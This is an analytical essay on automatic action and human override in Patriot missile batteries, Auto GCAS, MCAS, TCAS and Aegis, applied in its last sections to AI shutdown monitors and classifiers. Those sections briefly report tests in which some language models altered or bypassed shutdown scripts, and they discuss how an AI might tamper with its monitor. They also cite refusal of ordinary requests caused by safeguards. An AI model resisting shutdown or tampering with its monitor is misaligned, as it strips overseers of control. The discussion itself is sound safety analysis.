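The protocol under which Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 worked well against Iraqi missiles. None of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged caused any damage or killed anyone in the coalition. The Defense Science Board called eight of the engagements successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth a probable success.

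These targets were slow and stayed in one piece, unlike the Scuds of 1991, which broke up in flight. But they had a short range, and the coalition wanted to protect large areas and to hit the targets at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads. The board thought this made the job fairly demanding. With only nine engagements, the true success rate could be as low as 72 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, even if all nine succeeded.

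A Patriot battery's failure to engage a missile in 1991 led to more than nine times as many deaths as the two false triggers of 2003. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quotes a US government audit, which blamed a software error that grew the longer the computer ran. After more than 100 hours, the battery was looking for the missile in the wrong place. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

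Hawley criticizes automatic mode but accepts that some attacks require it. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who approve each shot may be unable to keep up. He also warns of operators who trust the automation too little and prevent it from acting when they should allow it to.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) simulated air-defense decisions under different time pressures. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, software assisted them in the moderate ones, and software made the decisions alone in the high-stress one. Time pressure is a good reason to automate a decision, but it does not make the software's classification more accurate.

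### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

The F-16 offers better evidence for automatic action. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g just before a collision would become unavoidable. The pilot can override it.

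Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because its figures are older. One of the pilots was a student who had lost consciousness during a high-speed maneuver. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder.

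Counting an intervention as a save means judging what would have happened without it. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with another fighter, the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but the manufacturer is sure of only one. The judgment is easy if the pilot was unconscious, but harder if the pilot was distracted and might have looked up in time.

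Before the Air Force introduced the system, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This suggests a failure rate below about 1 in 560. That is good enough for a maneuver meant for when the aircraft would otherwise crash, but the result is little evidence of how often the system would pull up unnecessarily.

The designers took false triggers seriously. They ranked their goals as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The system's purpose comes last because a sudden pull-up while the aircraft is connected to a tanker could itself cause a crash. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) points out that premature pull-ups also disrupt pilots' work and damage their trust.

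*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the resulting requirements. Auto GCAS must not act during refueling or landing, at an excessive angle of attack, or when equipment it depends on has failed. It must signal to pilots when a pull-up starts and ends, and they must be able to interrupt the pull-up or switch the system off.

On the original 737 MAX, by contrast, no message told pilots that MCAS had started, and they could not switch it off without losing electric trim. But the requirement about failed equipment would not have helped the Lion Air crews, because the aircraft's monitors did not detect the faulty angle-of-attack vane.

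Newer designs intervene more gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that continually calculates whether the aircraft could still return to a safe condition, such as level flight, without breaking a limit. The software leaves the pilot's commands unchanged when the aircraft is far from any limit, blends them with a prepared backup maneuver as it gets closer, and switches entirely to the backup at the limit.

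In 14 test scenarios over five flights on a modified F-16, the software kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, g-load and permitted area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. However, a false altitude reading could lead the software to steer the aircraft towards the ground.

### Überlingen and the USS *Vincennes*

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units exchange signals and issue instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend, which the pilots must carry out themselves.

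The controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS told them to climb, and the DHL crew's TCAS told them to descend, which they did. In the Russian cockpit, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and the Russian crew kept descending. The aircraft collided about half a minute after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

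TCAS gave the correct instructions. The two units had coordinated them, but the controller's screen did not show them. He was also working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled some of his warning equipment.

The crews would also have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller, because the Russian jet would have passed below the DHL aircraft, which would have stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. International rules were unclear about which took priority, and regulators later specified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it. Letting people overrule an automatic instruction can therefore make matters worse, particularly when someone else is relying on that instruction.

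In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* misread accurate data and shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The *Vincennes* was one of the first ships with Aegis, the system that USS *Gettysburg* was using when it shot down a friendly jet in 2024. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

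The crew was under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before. Expecting an attack may have made the mistaken report easier to believe.

It is less certain that an automatic launch rule would have spared the airliner. Software that compared successive altitudes would have detected the climb. But the airliner was flying towards the ship and could not answer an encrypted military IFF query, so a broadly written rule might have classified it as a threat, as Patriot's rule did with the Tornado.

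### A rule for deciding when to act

A simple calculation can show how sure a system or a person should be before acting. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, M the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and F the loss from acting when there is no danger. Assume for now that acting removes a real danger completely and causes no other loss.

The expected loss from doing nothing is then pM, and the expected loss from acting is (1 − p)F. Acting is better if

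```
p × M > (1 − p) × F
```

Adding pF to both sides gives p(M + F) > F. The threshold is therefore

```
p* = F / (F + M)
```

Suppose a ballistic missile would kill 20 people if it got through, and a mistaken launch would kill 2. If the number of deaths is all that matters, a crew should fire whenever the chance that a track is a missile exceeds 2/22, or about 9 percent. The crew should therefore fire at a track with a 10 percent chance of being a missile, even though it is nine times as likely to be friendly. This helps explain why the Army trained crews to fire early.

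If the interceptor might miss, M has to be multiplied by the chance of a hit. With an 80 percent chance, the threshold rises to 2/18, or about 11 percent.

The crew that shot down the Tornado was responding to an apparent anti-radiation missile, which would aim at the radar. A Patriot radar stands apart from the crew, and nobody was hurt when the F-16 hit one. If losing the radar is as bad as losing one life, counting both the equipment and the gap in the defenses, the threshold is 67 percent. It would be much lower if the loss exposed a town to chemical attack, but the crew still had a reason to demand more certainty than for a ballistic missile.

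The detector's accuracy affects p, and so does the number of real threats, since a missile alarm is less credible when nearly everything in the air is friendly. A crew that doesn't know p can apply the threshold only roughly.

For a single incident, the rule would let Auto GCAS pull up even when a crash is unlikely. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pull-up, the threshold is about a 0.1 percent chance of a crash. The designers nevertheless made the system wait until the last moment. Frequent false pull-ups would interfere with flying and could lead pilots to switch off the protection. F leaves out these cumulative effects when it covers only one mistake.

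### What a human check costs

A person who checks an alarm can stop a false trigger, but may take too long or make the wrong decision. Let d be the share of real dangers for which the check comes too late. Let a be the share of the remaining real dangers that the person wrongly rejects, and b the share of false alarms that the person wrongly approves. The expected loss with a check is

```
p × [d + (1 − d) × a] × M  +  (1 − p) × b × F
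```

In the ballistic missile example, suppose d and a are both 5 percent and b is 30 percent. The check then loses 9.75 percent of the real cases but prevents 70 percent of the false launches. The table gives the expected deaths per alarm, again assuming every interceptor works.

| Chance that the missile is real | Never fire | Fire after a human check | Fire automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.96 |
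| 10% | 2.00 | 0.74 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 18.00 | 1.82 | 0.20 |

With these figures, a human check is best when the chance of a real missile is between about 3 and 42 percent. Below that range the crew should hold fire, and above it the system should fire automatically.

If time is so short that the check comes too late for half of all real missiles, the range shrinks to between 6 and 12 percent. This is the best argument for Patriot's automatic mode, but it holds only if real missiles cause enough of the alarms.

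The value of the check also depends on how often the person catches a false alarm. If crews approve every alarm, b is 100 percent, and the check prevents no false launches but still causes delays. Hawley writes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. By this calculation, it can be worse than a fully automated system because it is also slower.

A quick check of the target's speed could have helped the Patriot crew recognize that the Tornado was not a missile. Theodore Postol of MIT told The Register that the only anti-radiation missile in the area flew at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado could not have exceeded about 0.8 times the speed of sound. If the display gave a reliable speed, a crew with up to a minute to decide could have compared it with those figures in seconds. Repeating the IFF query would have been just as quick, but it would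 probably have gone unanswered again.

### What makes a good candidate for automation

The terms in these formulas help explain why some tasks suit automation better than others. Independent inputs make a real danger easier to distinguish from a faulty reading. If the action is limited or reversible, a mistake does less harm. A system with a safe state can switch to it when its data may be wrong, and a workable override lets a person correct an error before it causes damage.

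| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first delivered | Patriot in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Navigation data, a terrain map and monitors for failed equipment | One vane at a time | Mainly one radar, plus IFF |
| Action | A brief pull-up | Trim movements that could repeat without an overall limit | A missile launch |
| Safe state | Flying upright and away from the ground | Switched off, because the aircraft flies safely without MCAS | None during a missile attack |
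| Override | The pilot can interrupt the pull-up | Trim switches stopped it only temporarily; cutout switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim | The crew can stop the launch or abort the missile, but may have only seconds |

MCAS could have been a good candidate for automatic action. Its task was limited, a second angle-of-attack vane was available, and the aircraft could fly without MCAS. Boeing's redesign relied on all three facts without changing the system's purpose.

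Patriot was a poor candidate by most of these standards, but it still needed automation against ballistic missiles because waiting was so dangerous. The Army could have reserved automatic mode for periods when a missile attack was likely, and done more to keep friendly aircraft out of the batteries' line of fire.

An override is useful only if the person has information the system lacks or can interpret the same information better. An F-16 pilot may know that a low pass over a ridge is deliberate. The Überlingen controller had less information than TCAS about what the two crews were about to do.

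### How writers on AI use these cases

Paul Scharre, who worked on US policy for autonomous weapons, wrote the preface to Hawley's paper and called the Army's experience with Patriot "vital" for understanding automation in lethal systems. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he proposed judging an autonomous weapon partly by how much damage it could do before a person regained control. This would have been a good test for MCAS, because each command looked modest but the commands could repeat until the stabilizer reached the end of its range.

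Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify targets and fire without a person's approval. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, while the Navy gave several sailors a part in identifying each track and warned them that the equipment could fail. But a 1991 Navy manual also told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not responded correctly to IFF (identification friend or foe). A crew following that instruction could shoot down a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

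Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved engaging a misidentified track. They do not say which incidents, but this fits the British account of the Tornado loss, in which the Patriot crew launched the missile. This evidence weakens the case for calling that loss an automatic engagement.

The comparison illustrates two policies but cannot show which is safer, because the Army and the Navy faced different threats and each had only a few accidents. The *Vincennes* killed almost 100 times as many people as Patriot did in 2003, mainly because it shot down an airliner. Kahn and colleagues do not claim that the Navy's approach is safe, and conclude that keeping a "human in the loop" cannot prevent every accident.

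They make a similar comparison between Airbus, whose software sets firm limits on what pilots can do, and Boeing, which traditionally gives pilots the final say. They find that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies and explains it consistently. Boeing departed from its usual approach when it let MCAS trim against a pilot's pull and left MCAS out of the manual. However, their paper discusses the crashes under automation bias, which is a poor description of crews who were fighting the automation.

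Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives automation too much of the blame for the loss of the Tornado. It treats automation and its speed as probably enough to cause the loss, although other systems might have prevented it. But the same software might have done no harm if the battery had had a link to headquarters or the Tornado's transponder had worked. And if the crew approved the launch, the speed of automatic firing was not the problem.

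*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites Patriot and Aegis among older weapons with autonomous functions. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in use, and that certification should examine them before the military awards a contract. This is true for operators, since no Patriot crew could add a confirmation step to the software during an engagement. But Boeing redesigned MCAS after the crashes, so review has to continue after a system enters service. The MAX had also passed certification, so the value of certification depends on the quality of its tests.

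The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) uses the MAX to warn that competition could lead AI companies to neglect safety. Boeing's efforts to avoid simulator training support the concern about commercial pressure. But the article calls the faulty system an autopilot, although MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off. It also says that Boeing had pleaded guilty, when the company had only agreed to do so.

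### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure.

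The act exempts purely military systems and leaves aircraft mainly to aviation law, so Article 14 would not directly govern Patriot or MCAS. Its requirements are still a useful test for both. MCAS would have failed that test because pilots did not know its abilities and limits. Cutting power to the trim motor stopped MCAS, but on the Ethiopian flight this left the stabilizer too far nose-down, which was not a safe state. Patriot's crews could refuse or abort a launch, but their training did little to help them interpret a doubtful track.

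Article 14 sets no time limit for an override. One that takes 30 seconds might be effective for software that screens job applications but useless in missile defense.

For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This reduces the risk that one person's mistake decides the outcome, but it helps less if both people look at the same misleading image. Similarly, two Patriot batteries with similar equipment both detected a missile that did not exist.

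### Shutting down an AI system

Like MCAS and Patriot, an automatic shutdown of an AI system would measure something, apply a rule and act. But MCAS moved a control surface and Patriot launched missiles, while a shutdown usually stops an activity, so a false trigger may do much less harm.

Auto GCAS is a closer comparison if the AI system takes the pilot's place. A fairly simple monitor watches a more complicated controller and intervenes when the controller gets too close to a limit. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes this as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until researchers can prove more about how neural networks behave.

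AI developers already use automatic halts. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carried out tasks in a web browser, and said that a separate model monitored it and could pause a suspicious task. The same year, Anthropic described classifiers that check a model's answer as it is written and can cut it off if it contains dangerous information, such as help with making chemical weapons. In Anthropic's tests, these safeguards reduced the success rate of attempts to extract such information from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

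Stopping one harmless answer is a small loss. If that loss counts as 1 and a dangerous answer as 10,000, it makes sense to stop any answer with more than about a 0.01 percent chance of being dangerous, so even weak evidence is enough. But at Anthropic's rate, a service with 10 million ordinary requests a day would wrongly refuse about 38,000 more of them. Some users might then switch to a model with fewer safeguards, much as pilots might turn off a collision avoidance system that keeps interrupting them.

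The comparison does not hold when the AI runs something that cannot safely stop. Switching off software steering a car at high speed, balancing a power grid or controlling a patient's ventilator could cause the harm that the shutdown was meant to prevent. If a false shutdown is as harmful as a missed danger, the threshold for shutdown is a 50 percent chance of danger. Lowering that threshold requires a fallback, such as a simpler controller that can bring the car to a stop, or a person with enough time to take over.

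The Air Force's restriction on Patriot after the loss of the F/A-18 prevented mistaken launches, but it would have left the batteries too slow to stop many ballistic missiles.

Even office work can stop at a bad moment. An AI agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records might leave two incomplete copies. If many companies use the same model, one false trigger could interrupt all of them at once. Stopping can also become more disruptive without any change to the software, as people give the model more work and lose the ability to do it themselves.

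A shutdown can also come too late, because stopping an agent does not retrieve a file it has already sent. Unlike the terrain that Auto GCAS guards against, an AI system may also be able to interfere with the trigger. In artificial tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, some language models altered or bypassed a script meant to shut them down, in some cases despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. A monitor therefore needs evidence that the AI system cannot change, such as network records kept on a separate computer. If the monitor relied on the system's own reports, one failure could corrupt both the system and the check.

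Developers can often pause an agent or cut off its network access before shutting it down. This gives a person time to investigate, which a Patriot crew rarely had. The pause has to last until someone has examined the records and decided whether to let the agent continue. If the agent resumes automatically after a few minutes, or if a busy employee approves every restart, the pause will only delay the harm.
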